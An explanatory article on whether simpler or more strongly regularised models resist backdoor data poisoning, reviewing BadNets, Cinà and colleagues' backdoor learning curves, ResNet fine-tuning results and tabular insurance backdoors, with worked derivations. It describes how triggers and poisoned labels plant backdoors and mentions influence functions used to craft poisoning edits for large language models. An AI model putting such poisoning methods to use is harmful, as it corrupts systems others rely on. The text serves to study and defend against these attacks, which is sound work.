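# Does lowering model complexity weaken data-poisoning backdoors, and why?

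## What is a backdoor attack, and what does model complexity mean?

A backdoor attack tampers with a machine-learning model so that it behaves normally unless its input contains a particular mark, called the trigger, in which case it gives an answer the attacker chose. The usual target is a classifier, a program that learns to sort inputs into categories from a training set of examples labeled with the right answers. In backdoor poisoning, the attacker slips examples into the training set that contain the trigger and are labeled with the attacker's answer. A model trained on this mixture learns both the real task and a second rule, which is to give the attacker's answer whenever the trigger appears. The trigger can be a patch of pixels, a faint overlay across a whole photograph or a phrase in a text.

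The US standards institute NIST (2025) credits the first backdoor attack to Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*. They built a road-sign classifier that classified a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it as a speed-limit sign. Later experiments suggested that simpler models pick up backdoors less readily. If that held in general, simplifying a model would be an easy defence, because whoever trains it wouldn't have to find the poisoned data first. Whether it holds depends a good deal on what "simpler" means.

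### One attack from start to finish

A small task with two classes is enough to illustrate a backdoor attack. In *Backdoor Learning Curves*, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers to tell handwritten 7s from 1s, using 1,500 training images and 500 test images from MNIST, a standard collection of digits. Each image is 28 by 28 pixels, so the classifier's input is a list of 784 brightness values between 0 and 1.

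The attacker stamps a patch of 3 by 3 pixels into the lower right corner of 10% of the training images (150 of 1,500) and changes their labels, so that a stamped 7 is labeled "1" and a stamped 1 is labeled "7". The victim then trains on all the images as usual. Afterwards the experimenter runs the classifier on the test images twice, once without the patch and once with it in the same corner.

A linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so a given patch always pushes the total in the same direction and can't turn both 7s into 1s and 1s into 7s. Cinà and colleagues therefore used two patches, one for each true digit. Gu and colleagues attacked a neural network, which can combine pixels in more complicated ways, and a single mark was enough to shift every predicted digit up by one.

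The two standard measures are clean accuracy, the share of unmarked test images that the classifier gets right, and attack success rate, the share of triggered test images that receive the attacker's label. The attacker wants both to be high. Both were high when Gu and colleagues tried all 90 ways of relabelling one digit as another, with a single bright pixel as the trigger. The poisoned network's error rate on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points above the unpoisoned network's. Its error rate on triggered images, scored against the attacker's labels, never exceeded 0.09%.

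Neither measure means much alone. A classifier that ignores its input and always answers "1" gets about half of the 7-and-1 test images right. It also gives the attacker's intended answer on about half of the triggered images, because about half of those are 7s. So a defence that lowers the attack success rate to 50% on this task by making the classifier useless has achieved nothing. A classifier with no backdoor that errs on 2% of images will also show an attack success rate of around 2%, provided that the patch itself does not cause extra errors.

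### Who the attacker is, and what other poisoners want

Gu and colleagues consider a victim who outsources training to the attacker. The attacker can alter the data, change the training settings or even set the weights by hand, as long as the finished model passes an accuracy check on images the victim has held back. The backdoored model passes because those images don't contain the trigger.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, assumed a much weaker attacker, who knows neither the model nor the rest of the training data and can only add a few examples. Adding about 50 images to a face-recognition training set of around 600,000 gave an attack success rate above 90%. A simpler model could be a defence only against this kind of attacker, because the victim still trains the model and sets its complexity.

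The poison fraction, p, is the share of poisoned examples in the training set. It was 10% in the digit example and less than 0.01% in the face-recognition attack. Gu and colleagues found that a larger p lowered the error on triggered images but raised it on clean ones. (They added stamped copies to the full training set, so their 10% is about 9.1% of the enlarged set.) NIST calls poisoning difficult to mount in the real world because it takes some control over training, but it also notes that an attacker with little money could control a fraction of the public datasets on which developers train.

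Many poisoning attacks don't use triggers. An availability attack, such as one that flips labels in bulk, aims to make the model worse at everything, and NIST notes that ordinary accuracy figures usually expose it. A targeted attack changes the answer on a few chosen inputs. In the classification used by *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of the field, a backdoor differs from both because the attacker must also place the trigger in the test data after training. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) describes every attack in terms of two datasets, one on which the attacker wants the model to fail and another on which it should keep working. For a backdoor, the first dataset is the second with the trigger added.

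*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) still uses the distinction between backdoors and other kinds of poisoning, which limits what counts as evidence. If constraining a model protects its overall accuracy against flipped labels, that doesn't show that the constraint protects against backdoors, because backdoors don't threaten overall accuracy. Cinà and colleagues note that most earlier work on what makes poisoning succeed had studied attacks other than backdoors.

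### The classifiers

Much of the evidence comes from classifiers far simpler than a modern neural network, partly because mathematicians can analyze them exactly. The linear ones compute a score f(x) = w·x + b, where x is the list of pixel values, w holds one weight per pixel and b is a constant. For example, a positive score might mean the image is a "7" and a negative score might mean it is a "1". Training methods for linear classifiers differ in how they choose w.

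The ridge classifier codes the two labels as +1 and −1 and uses the weights w that minimise Σ(yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² + λ‖w‖². The first term is the sum of the squared differences between each training example's label yᵢ and its score f(xᵢ). The second term grows with the size of the weights, and the regularisation strength λ determines how much it counts, so a larger λ means smaller weights and a simpler model. Values of λ from different papers are hard to compare because the formula varies. Kakade's lecture notes, *Ridge Regression; Dimensionality Reduction; and Feature Selection*, divide the sum by the number of examples, so with 1,500 training images a λ of 1 in that version equals a λ of 1,500 in the version above.

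The logistic classifier keeps the penalty but replaces the squared error with the loss log(1 + exp(−y·f(x))). This loss is close to zero for an example well on the correct side of the decision boundary. For an example far on the wrong side, it grows roughly in proportion to the distance, while ridge's loss grows with the square of the distance. Other things being equal, a badly misplaced example, such as a mislabelled one, therefore influences a logistic classifier less than a ridge classifier.

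The support vector machine, or SVM, uses the loss max(0, 1 − y·f(x)), which is exactly zero for any example that clears a safety margin around the boundary. Only examples on or inside the margin, or on the wrong side of it, affect the result. SVM software usually puts the adjustable weight, called C, on the errors instead of the penalty, so C is proportional to 1/λ and a small C has the same effect as a large λ. According to the documentation of scikit-learn, a widely used programming library, a lower C gives a wider margin and a simpler decision function but reduces training accuracy. The two scales are easy to mix up, and Cinà and colleagues used C on a 2021 workshop poster, where small values mean low complexity, and λ in the later paper, where large values do.

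All three methods can learn curved boundaries by using a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. The score becomes f(x) = Σαᵢk(xᵢ, x) + b, a weighted sum of the new image's similarity to each training image, and training sets the weights αᵢ. The radial basis function (RBF) kernel is k(x, x′) = exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²). It equals 1 for identical images and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows, faster for larger γ. Some papers write the same kernel with a width ℓ, the distance over which inputs count as similar, where γ = 1/(2ℓ²).

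Cinà and colleagues varied γ from 0.0005 to 0.05 on the digit images, which corresponds to kernel widths from about 32 down to about 3. Two 784-pixel images can be at most 28 apart, so at the lowest γ any two images have a similarity of at least 0.67. Every training image then contributes to every prediction, and the score can change only gradually from one image to another. At the highest γ, two images 10 apart have a similarity of 0.007, so the classifier can treat separate neighbourhoods of images almost independently.

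| Symbol | What it sets | The model is simpler when it is |
|---|---|---|
| λ | Price of large weights | large |
| C | Price of training errors in an SVM; proportional to 1/λ | small |
| γ | How fast RBF similarity falls with distance | small |
| ℓ | Width of the RBF kernel; γ = 1/(2ℓ²) | large |

### Counting what a penalised model can fit

A kernel classifier has one weight per training image, so its number of parameters is a poor measure of its flexibility. The effective degrees of freedom are a more useful measure. The kernel matrix K is a square table of the similarities between all pairs of training images. For kernel ridge regression with no constant b, *Tight Kernel Query Complexity of Kernel Ridge Regression and Kernel k-means Clustering* (2019) gives the best weights as α = (K + λI)⁻¹y, where y is the list of labels and I is the identity matrix. The scores on the training images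 are then K(K + λI)⁻¹y.

Linear algebra splits K into independent patterns across the training set, each with an eigenvalue σ that measures its strength. One pattern might be high on all the 7s and low on all the 1s, another high on a handful of slanted 7s and near zero elsewhere. The fit keeps a fraction σ/(σ + λ) of whatever part of the labels follows a given pattern. Adding up these fractions gives the effective degrees of freedom. With three patterns of strength 100, 10 and 1, the sum works out like this:

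| Eigenvalue σ | Fraction kept at λ = 1 | Fraction kept at λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| Effective degrees of freedom | 2.4 | 1.5 |

Raising λ tenfold removes less than a tenth of the strongest pattern's weight but more than four fifths of the weakest's. Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman (2009), in *Elements of Statistical Learning*, describe the same behaviour in linear ridge regression, which shrinks low-variance directions in the data more than high-variance ones. If a trigger is among the weak patterns, a defender should be able to remove it by raising λ without doing much harm to the real task. Whether the trigger is among them depends on the patch, the images and the poison fraction, so it can't be determined from the formula alone.

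*Data-driven calibration of linear estimators with minimal penalties* (2009) proves that the effective degrees of freedom fall from n, the number of training examples, at λ = 0 to zero as λ grows without limit. In between, they play the same role as the number of input dimensions in ordinary ridge regression, according to *Kernel Ridge Regression via Partitioning* (2016). *How Many Machines Can We Use in Parallel Computing* (2018) gives a rough way to estimate them, which is to count the eigenvalues larger than λ, provided the eigenvalues fall off quickly. In the example, this gives 2 and 1, while the true values are 2.4 and 1.5.

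For the RBF kernel, *Uniform convergence for Gaussian kernel ridge regression* (2025) proves that the count grows no faster than a constant times (ln(1/λ))^d, where d is the number of input dimensions. This growth is very slow for two or three inputs, but for digit images with 784 pixels the exponent is 784, and the bound isn't useful. The formula is exact for squared error but only approximate for logistic classifiers and SVMs, and it doesn't apply directly to a neural network that learns its own features.

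### Five things that go by the name of complexity

Model complexity can refer to five quantities: parameter count, weight norm (the overall size of the weights, ‖w‖), effective degrees of freedom, sharpness (how strongly the model's output responds to a small change in the input) and training time. Chen and colleagues equate a deep network's capacity with its parameter count. Cinà and colleagues apply "complexity" to the settings λ and γ, the weight norm, the number of passes through the training data (10 against 50) and the choice between a smaller and a larger neural network. Statisticians often mean effective degrees of freedom, and other researchers mean sharpness.

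Measures of model complexity often change together, which is probably why they share a name, but they don't have to. Raising λ in a linear classifier for the digits lowers its weight norm and degrees of freedom, but the parameter count stays at 785. If brightness is measured from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, every weight can be divided by 255 without changing any predictions, so a smaller norm need not mean a simpler rule. More training passes usually increase the weights without adding parameters. In a linear classifier, sharpness and norm are the same thing, since the score changes by at most ‖w‖ per unit of change in the image. With a narrow RBF kernel they differ, and modest weights can produce a score that changes steeply from one image to the next.

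Degrees of freedom are one measure of model complexity. In ridge regression, they depend on the training images and on λ, but not on the labels. Stamping 150 images with a trigger therefore gives the same degrees of freedom whether or not their labels are flipped, even though the model has a backdoor to learn only if they are. The weights will generally differ between the two models. So if learning a backdoor makes a ridge classifier "more complex", as some researchers say, that complexity must be measured in some other way.

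For the same reason, an experiment in which a larger λ weakens a backdoor is no evidence that a network with fewer layers would resist one. Several published defences rest on that inference anyway, or at least make it easy to draw. Some prune neurons from a trained network, some train on altered copies of the images (data augmentation), and some limit how far any single example can move the weights (gradient shaping). Cinà and colleagues, who measured the effect of complexity directly, grouped these defences together as ways of reducing it, and wrote that from the earlier work "it remains unclear why reducing complexity alleviates the threat of backdoor poisoning". They propose that a model has to become more complex to learn the backdoor, and that strong regularisation prevents this.

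*Evolutionary Trigger Detection and Lightweight Model Repair Based Backdoor Defense* (2024) reports a widespread belief that the trigger acts as a shortcut through the model, but still no consensus on how a backdoor works inside the model's structure. An explanation needs to show why a constraint on the whole model would weaken its response to the patch in the corner more than its ability to tell a 7 from a 1, and which of the five quantities is responsible when this happens.

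## Does a simpler classifier resist backdoors in experiments?

Cinà and colleagues trained each type of classifier at many levels of complexity and attacked every version with a backdoor. They published the work as a workshop paper in 2021, a longer preprint in 2022 and a journal article in 2024. Simpler classifiers mostly resisted the backdoor better, and some stayed accurate on clean images. The evidence that simplicity helps is good for linear classifiers on handwritten digits, mixed for photographs and limited for neural networks.

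### Adding the poison gradually

Comparing a model trained on clean data with one trained on poisoned data shows whether an attack worked, but not how readily the model learned the backdoor. To measure that, Cinà and colleagues gave the poisoned examples an adjustable weight, β. Training then looks for the model weights w that minimise

L(clean data, w) + β · L(poisoned data, w) + λΩ(w)

Here L is the loss on a set of examples and Ω(w) is the penalty on large weights, usually ‖w‖². The parameter β sets how much each poisoned example counts in training relative to a clean one. At β = 0 training ignores the poisoned examples, and at β = 1 they count as much as clean ones, as happens when a victim trains on the set without knowing it is poisoned.

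For each β, the experimenter finds the best weights, w*(β), and computes the loss on test images that carry the trigger, using the attacker's labels. The backdoor learning curve plots this loss against β. If the curve falls steeply at a small β, the model learns the backdoor even when the poisoned examples have little weight in training. In a toy example with two-dimensional points and an RBF support vector machine, the loss fell quickly as β increased when λ was 1, but became low only near β = 1 when λ was 10.

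The steepness of the curve at its start is a natural summary of how fast the model learns the backdoor, and for classifiers like these it follows from a short calculation. At the best weights, the gradient of the whole expression with respect to w is zero. When β rises slightly, the weights have to move so that the gradient stays zero:

H · (dw*/dβ) + g_poison = 0

H is the matrix of second derivatives of the whole expression, which measures how steeply the expression rises as the weights leave their best values. The other term, g_poison, is the gradient of the loss on the poisoned training examples, the only part that β multiplies. Solving for the movement of the weights gives

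dw*/dβ = −H⁻¹ g_poison

Let g_test be the gradient of the loss on the triggered test images. By the chain rule, that loss changes at the rate

dL/dβ = −g_test · H⁻¹ g_poison

So the backdoor takes hold quickly if the poisoned training images push the weights in a direction that helps on triggered test images, and if the rest of the expression puts up little resistance in that direction. A penalty of λ‖w‖² adds 2λ to the resistance in every direction. (The calculation assumes that the loss has second derivatives. The SVM's loss has a corner where it doesn't, and the authors borrowed from work on training SVMs incrementally the assumption that the solution stays optimal as β grows.)

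Both gradients are sums over examples, so the result is a sum over pairs of one poisoned training image and one triggered test image. Each term is an influence function, which estimates how the loss on one test example would change if one training example counted slightly more. Influence functions come from robust statistics, and Koh and Liang used them in 2017 to trace a model's predictions back to its training examples. Attackers can use them too. *Infusion* (2026) applies them at the scale of large language models to work out small edits to training documents that would change a model's behaviour.

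Because raw slopes can take any size, Cinà and colleagues squeezed them into the range from −1 to 1:

θ = −(2/π) · arctan(dL/dβ at β = 0)

They called θ the backdoor learning slope. The first small amount of poison hardly changes the loss on triggered images when θ is near 0, but lowers it sharply when θ is near 1.

A ridge classifier with a single trigger pixel is simple enough to work out by hand. Suppose the pixel is dark in every clean image and bright in every triggered one. The clean model gives one class of images a score of −1, the attacker wants +1, there are 150 poisoned images, and all weights except the trigger pixel's weight v stay fixed. The clean images don't constrain v, so the only curvature in v is 2λ, from the penalty. Each poisoned image has a loss of (2 − v)², whose gradient at v = 0 is −4. As β increases from 0, v starts to grow at a rate of 4 × 150/(2λ) = 300/λ, and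 the average loss on triggered test images changes at a rate of −1,200/λ. After full training at β = 1, v equals 300/(150 + λ).

| λ | Raw slope | θ | Final score of a triggered image | Attack works? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | −0.12 | 0.08 | −0.97 | no |
| 1,000 | −1.2 | 0.56 | −0.74 | no |
| 100 | −12 | 0.95 | +0.20 | yes |
| 10 | −120 | 0.99 | +0.88 | yes |

In this example θ rises as the attack gets stronger, but it flattens out near the top, where the last two rows differ tenfold in raw slope but by only 0.04 in θ. θ also depends on how the loss is computed. Summing the loss over 500 test images instead of averaging it would multiply every raw slope by 500 and push all four values of θ above 0.98. Values of θ are therefore comparable only if they come from the same type of loss, computed in the same way. On the digits, the published slopes for ridge classifiers are plotted on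 an axis from about 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻¹, and those for logistic classifiers on an axis from about 10⁻⁴ to 1, although both types learned the backdoor almost perfectly under a weak penalty.

### Results for linear and kernel classifiers

The experiments used three collections of images. Besides the 7s and 1s, Cinà and colleagues used two more pairs of MNIST digits, 3 versus 0 and 5 versus 2, on which their models were also highly accurate. From CIFAR10, a set of small color photographs, they took airplanes versus frogs, birds versus dogs, and airplanes versus trucks. From Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, they took tench (a fish) versus trucks, cassette players versus churches, and tench versus parachutes. Every pair had as many images as the 7s and 1s.

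The digit classifiers worked on raw pixels. For the photographs, AlexNet, a pretrained neural network, first extracted features from each image, and the simple classifier worked on those. So only the last stage was simple for photographs, and a trigger had to pass through a fixed neural network to reach it.

On the digits, the trigger was a patch of 3 by 3 pixels, or 6 by 6 for a stronger attack. On CIFAR10, the patch was 8 by 8 or 16 by 16. On Imagenette, the trigger was a pattern over the whole image, with a maximum intensity of 10 (almost imperceptible) or 75. The poison fraction was 1%, 10% or 20% for the learning curves and 10% for most other measurements.

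According to the journal article, the linear classifiers used ten values of λ from 0.0001 to 100, with the lower end extended to 0.00001 for Imagenette. The RBF support vector machines used 50 combinations of ten values of λ, from 0.1 to 100, and five values of γ. The values of γ were lower for CIFAR10 (0.0001 to 0.01) and Imagenette (0.00001 to 0.001) than for the digits.

As expected, the learning curves showed that the loss on triggered images fell faster when λ was smaller, the poison fraction was larger, or the trigger was bigger or more visible. For RBF classifiers, this loss fell more slowly when γ was smaller. The loss on clean images stayed almost constant for sufficiently flexible classifiers, even at high poison fractions.

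The workshop paper by Cinà and colleagues has the clearest numbers. It reports the attack success rate under a strong and a weak penalty at a poison fraction of 10%. Each cell in the table below gives the rate under the strong penalty first. On the digits, λ was 10 and 0.01 for the logistic classifier, 100 and 0.1 for the linear SVM, and 1,000 and 1 for ridge. On the photographs, λ was 1,000 and 0.1 for the logistic classifier, 10,000 and 0.1 for the linear SVM, and 10,000 and 100 for ridge.

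| Task | Logistic | Linear SVM | Ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 1 | 28% / 96% | 19% / 96% | 3% / 100% |
| 3 and 0 | 26% / 97% | 7% / 97% | 2% / 100% |
| 5 and 2 | 31% / 92% | 9% / 91% | 5% / 99% |
| Airplane and frog | 42% / 93% | 32% / 92% | 27% / 95% |
| Airplane and truck | 45% / 89% | 31% / 87% | 27% / 93% |
| Bird and dog | 41% / 85% | 36% / 85% | 33% / 90% |

The stronger penalty lowered the attack success rate in all 18 comparisons, by 44 to 98 percentage points. Clean accuracy was above 90% at every setting tested in the workshop paper except one, an RBF classifier with a γ of 0.05 and a λ of 10, where it was 75%. The authors concluded that there is a region of settings where a classifier does the real task well and the backdoor fails.

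That conclusion looks right for ridge classifiers on digits, where the attack success rate of 2% to 5% is about what ordinary mistakes would produce in a classifier with no backdoor. On the photographs, clean accuracy was above 90%, so ordinary mistakes would explain a rate below 10%, but the strongly penalised classifiers gave the attacker's answer on 27% to 45% of images. The journal article's description, "essentially unable to learn the backdoor samples", is too strong for these cases, because an attacker who can try several times may be content with one success in three.

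The 90% floor is also loose for tasks this easy. A digit classifier that fell from 99% to 91% accuracy would still meet it but make nine times as many mistakes. The plots of clean accuracy suggest that the actual loss was often small, but the papers don't tabulate it, so it's hard to say how much accuracy the classifiers lost for each point of resistance they gained.

For RBF support vector machines, the best compromise combined a large λ with a small γ. Cinà and colleagues checked this without relying on the slope by training a classifier on poisoned data at each combination of λ and γ, for airplanes versus frogs and tench versus trucks. Large λ and small γ were again best, and λ mattered more than γ. The slope θ was also a reasonably good guide to attack success here, since the two rose roughly in step in the workshop paper's plot for airplanes and frogs.

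Stronger triggers shrink the region and, in at least one case, seem to remove it. Judging by the plots for tench and trucks, some ridge classifiers kept the attack success rate near zero when the trigger was almost imperceptible, but none kept it much below 60% at the higher intensity. A penalty strong enough for one trigger can therefore be too weak for another, and the attacker chooses the trigger. However, people and filters can spot a larger or brighter trigger more easily.

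### Which way does λ run?

The papers contain some contradictions that matter when applying these results. The journal article defines λ as 1/C, so a large λ means a simple model, and the learning curves and success rates above all fit that definition. But the article also states that, for linear classifiers, the region of high clean accuracy and low attack success "equals low-regularized classifiers", which is the opposite of its main finding.

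The same reversal appears in two illustrations of the training images that most influenced a prediction. For the digits, Cinà and colleagues labeled an SVM with λ = 0.01 as high-complexity and one with λ = 0.001 as low-complexity. For the photographs, the values were 0.1 and 0.00001. Under the article's own definition, the labels should be swapped. The workshop paper likewise says that the best compromise comes "when λ and γ are small, i.e., when the classifier is strongly regularized".

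All three passages make sense if the numbers are values of C, the scale the authors used on their 2021 poster. They probably changed the notation and missed a few places. The measured success rates leave little doubt about the direction of the effect, but a reader who took the sentence about linear classifiers literally would choose the most vulnerable models.

A second inconsistency is in the range of λ. The journal paper's stated range for linear classifiers stops at 100, but its learning curves include ridge classifiers with λ = 1,000 on digits and λ = 100,000 on CIFAR10. In the workshop paper, a ridge classifier with λ = 100 on airplanes and frogs had an attack success rate of 95%, so someone who searched only the stated range might find no robust ridge classifier for those images.

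### Do the weights have to grow?

To test their explanation, that a model has to become more complex to learn a backdoor, Cinà and colleagues followed the weights as β rose from 0 to 1 and recorded two quantities:

ρ = ‖w*(β)‖

ν = ½ (1 − cosine of the angle between w*(0) and w*(β))

ρ is the weight norm, whose square is the usual penalty term. ν measures how far the weights have turned from those of the clean model. It is 0 if the two weight vectors point in the same direction, 0.5 if they are at right angles and 1 if they are opposite. A ν of 0.3, near the top of the range plotted for 7s and 1s, is an angle of about 66 degrees. Plotting ρ against ν shows whether a model learns the backdoor by making its weights larger, by changing their direction or both.

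As the linear classifiers learned the backdoor, the norm of their weights grew. Pictures of an SVM's weights on the digits show that, after poisoning, the weights were larger overall and had high values in the lower right corner, where the trigger sits. The pictures for airplanes and frogs also show higher values in that corner.

The RBF classifiers with a small γ behaved much like linear classifiers, and their norm had to grow for them to learn the backdoor. Those with a large γ and a small λ learned it without a noticeable increase in norm. The digit task with 5s and 2s was also an exception. Its clean classifier was "already quite complex", in the authors' words, and didn't become more complex.

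These exceptions weaken the explanation. The claim becomes that a model must grow more complex to learn a backdoor unless it is already complex enough, and it's hard to think of a result that would contradict that. To be testable, the claim would need a threshold, a value of ρ or another measure below which a given trigger can't work, and the study doesn't provide one.

The result for linear classifiers is also close to unavoidable. The corner pixels are dark in nearly all clean digits, so giving them weight would barely help a penalised linear classifier on the digit task, but it must add weight there to respond to a patch. The same would be true of any rule about pixels that the digit task ignores, including a harmless one. The study didn't train on a harmless rule for comparison, so we can't tell whether backdoors are special. The measurements do show that learning a backdoor increases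 a linear classifier's weight norm, which is the quantity that λ penalises. How much norm a particular trigger needs, and why the penalty harms the real task less, are questions for the theory of penalties and kernels.

The pictures of influential training images are consistent with this result. For a randomly chosen test image, many of the seven most influential training images contained the trigger when the SVM was complex, but not when it was simple. These pictures only illustrate the effect, because they cover one test image per collection.

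### Two neural networks

The 2021 paper left open whether any of this applies to deep networks. In the later versions, Cinà and colleagues added ResNet18 and ResNet50, two standard image-recognition networks with 18 and 50 layers. Both were already trained on ImageNet, the collection that Imagenette is taken from. The researchers fine-tuned them (trained them further) on all ten Imagenette classes, using 70% of the images for training and 30% for testing. The attack's target for each class was the next class. They trained each network for either 10 or 50 epochs (passes through the training data).

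The slope formula is unstable for deep networks, so the authors estimated the slope from two networks, one trained at β = 0 and the other at β = h. They divided the difference in loss by h, then applied the arctan. The table gives their results for the smallest and largest h.

| Network | p | Epochs | θ (h = 0.01) | θ (h = 1) | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 5% | 10 | 0.9955 | 0.9026 | 41.6% | 95.9% |
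| ResNet18 | 5% | 50 | 0.9986 | 0.9281 | 52.6% | 97.4% |
| ResNet50 | 5% | 10 | 0.9965 | 0.9169 | 72.0% | 97.8% |
| ResNet50 | 5% | 50 | 0.9992 | 0.9377 | 80.7% | 98.8% |
| ResNet18 | 15% | 10 | 0.9955 | 0.9189 | 88.0% | 95.7% |
| ResNet18 | 15% | 50 | 0.9987 | 0.9384 | 88.9% | 97.2% |
| ResNet50 | 15% | 10 | 0.9966 | 0.9231 | 94.4% | 98.3% |
| ResNet50 | 15% | 50 | 0.9992 | 0.9403 | 95.1% | 98.9% |

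At a poison fraction of 5%, training for 50 epochs instead of 10 raised the attack success rate by about 11 points for ResNet18 and 9 points for ResNet50. At 15%, the change was less than one point for either network. Shorter training therefore offered some protection at the lower poison fraction but practically none at the higher one. It also lowered clean accuracy by 0.6 to 1.5 points.

The choice of network made a bigger difference. At 5% poison, the attack success rate was about 30 points higher on ResNet50 than on ResNet18 after 10 epochs and 28 points higher after 50. At 15%, the gap was about 6 points. ResNet50 was also better at the real task in every comparison, so it may simply learn everything more effectively in the same number of epochs. The networks differ in both depth and size, and may not have started out equally good at the real task, so comparing only these two can't separate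 the possible causes.

The effect of epochs has an alternative explanation too. Both networks had already learned to recognise the ten classes during their ImageNet training, so the real task needed only small adjustments, whereas the trigger was new to them. Stopping early would then hurt the backdoor more than the real task because the networks started learning the backdoor later. Early stopping may still be useful to a defender, but its effect isn't evidence that the 10-epoch network was too simple to represent the backdoor. The table also gives only one figure for each setting and no measure of variation between runs, so differences of less than one point could be due to chance.

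The slope fails as a measure of vulnerability on these networks. All 32 published values, for four choices of h, are above 0.9. ResNet18 trained for 10 epochs has a slope of 0.9955 at h = 0.01 whether the poison fraction is 5% or 15%, but the attack success rate is 41.6% in one case and 88.0% in the other. At that h, the slope perfectly separates the 10-epoch networks from the 50-epoch ones but is almost unrelated to how often the attack works. Larger values of h are only slightly better. At h = 1, the ResNet18 with an attack success rate of 52.6% has a higher slope than the ResNet50 with a rate of 94.4%.

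Part of the problem is that the arctan hides a sizeable difference between the raw slopes, which are roughly −140 for 0.9955 and −800 for 0.9992. The other part is the division by h. The loss on triggered images can easily differ by 0.1 between two training runs of the same network, and dividing that difference by 0.01 would give a θ of 0.94.

### Could a defender use the slope?

In the 2022 preprint, Cinà and colleagues suggested that, for linear and kernel classifiers, the slope could speed up the search for settings that are both accurate and robust, because computing it doesn't require retraining on poisoned data for every setting. They dropped this suggestion from the journal article.

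There are good reasons to drop the formula. Computing it requires the gradients for the poisoned training images and for triggered test images, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger has neither. It also requires the model at β = 0, which is trained with the poison switched off. A defender who can train that model already has one without the backdoor.

A defender with trusted data could invent a trigger, poison a copy of the data and compute the slope for that trigger. But the result would apply only to the invented trigger, and in the experiments, the amount of regularisation needed depended on the trigger's size and visibility. Cinà and colleagues now recommend regularising as much as possible while keeping clean accuracy acceptable, which doesn't require the slope. It is unclear whether this advice holds up when the attacker anticipates it.

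### Insurance data

All the results so far concern images. In *Backdoor attacks on DNN and GBDT*, Kühlem, Otten and colleagues (2024) tested backdoors on tables of insurance records, where a trigger is a combination of ordinary entries. One trigger was a customer with heart disease who lives in York and works as an accountant. The attacker adds records with that combination and a false outcome to the training data.

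The experiments used two datasets. In the first, a model predicts how much a health insurance customer will claim, on a scale from about 1,100 to 64,000, and the attacker wants a low prediction of 12,645. In the second, a model flags fraudulent car insurance claims, and the attacker wants a claim to pass as honest. The training sets had 11,123 and 12,335 records. A neural network and a set of gradient-boosted trees were trained on each dataset. Gradient boosting builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The network's size was varied through its number of parameters, and the trees' size mainly through the maximum number of leaves, the end points where a tree gives its answer.

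| Dataset and model | Sizes compared | Effect of size on the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Health claims, network | 2,641, 14,371 and 52,291 parameters | no apparent difference |
| Health claims, trees | 10, 25 and 41 leaves | smaller trees resisted better |
| Car fraud, network | 701, 11,501 and 43,001 parameters | largest network slightly less resistant |
| Car fraud, trees | 52, 100 and 150 leaves | no notable difference |
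| Car fraud, trees | 500 leaves, with other limits relaxed | far less resistant |

When comparing model sizes, Kühlem and colleagues added identical copies of one record to the training data and checked the prediction for that same record. This tests whether a model memorises a record, which is narrower than testing whether a backdoor's trigger works on other customers. They checked 20 altered records that shared only the trigger in their main experiments, but not in the size comparison.

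The two datasets gave very different results. On the health data, a single added record halved the prediction for that record. On the fraud data, the attack usually needed at least 200 copies, and most versions of it failed on altered records even after 1,000 additions. The study suggests that the data was probably a main reason for the difference. The health records have fewer columns, and some of the influential ones contain rare values that make good triggers. The original health network was also more complex, with 52,291 parameters compared with 701 in the original fraud network, but the datasets differ in too many other ways to attribute the difference in results to complexity with confidence.

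The maximum number of leaves per tree mattered on the health data but not on the fraud data, probably because of the other settings. In the original fraud model, every leaf had to contain at least 170 training records, and each tree used only 36% of about 15,000 records (including synthetic fraud cases added to balance the data). Each tree could therefore have only a little over 30 leaves, so raising the maximum from 52 to 150 could have had hardly any effect. The version with 500 leaves also had a lower minimum of 20 records per leaf and allowed more trees, and it was much easier to attack. On the health data, the minimum was only 27 records, so the trees had room for far more than 41 leaves, and lowering the maximum to 10 did constrain them.

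Something similar may have happened with the health network, whose resistance didn't visibly change when its parameter count was cut by a factor of 20. Every version used the same weight penalty and trained until its error on held-out records stopped falling. Kühlem and colleagues suggest that this early stopping reduced the effect of size. If so, the large network wasn't using most of its extra capacity, and removing that capacity didn't hinder the attack.

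## How do the penalty and the kernel width limit a trigger's effect?

Cinà and colleagues found that RBF support vector machines resisted backdoors best with a large λ and a small γ. Both settings appear in the same inequality, which limits how far a trigger can move a classifier's score. The inequality doesn't explain why a strong penalty weakens the backdoor more than the real task. This difference depends largely on how many training examples support each one and on how similar a triggered image still is to its true class.

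### A limit on what a trigger can do

A kernel k maps each image x to a point φ(x) in a very high-dimensional space, where k(x, x′) is the dot product of φ(x) and φ(x′). The classifier f(x) = w·φ(x) + b is linear in that space. The penalty acts on the norm ‖f‖, which is the length of w. In terms of the weights αᵢ on the training images, ‖f‖² = ΣᵢΣⱼ αᵢαⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ).

When an attacker adds a trigger δ to an image x, the score changes by

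f(x + δ) − f(x) = w·(φ(x + δ) − φ(x))

The constant b cancels. A dot product can't exceed the product of the two lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), so the change is at most ‖f‖ times the distance between φ(x) and φ(x + δ). The square of that distance is k(x, x) + k(x + δ, x + δ) − 2k(x, x + δ). For an RBF kernel the first two terms equal 1, so

|f(x + δ) − f(x)| ≤ ‖f‖ · √(2 − 2exp(−γ‖δ‖²))

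A larger λ lowers the first factor and a smaller γ lowers the second. *Lipschitz and Hölder Continuity in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2023) gives the general version for any kernel. For the RBF kernel, φ(x) moves by at most 1/ℓ per unit of change in the image. Reverdi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derive this well-known result from a more general formula in *Lipschitz bounds for integral kernels*. For a trigger whose norm ‖δ‖ is much smaller than the kernel width ℓ, the limit is therefore roughly ‖f‖ · ‖δ‖/ℓ.

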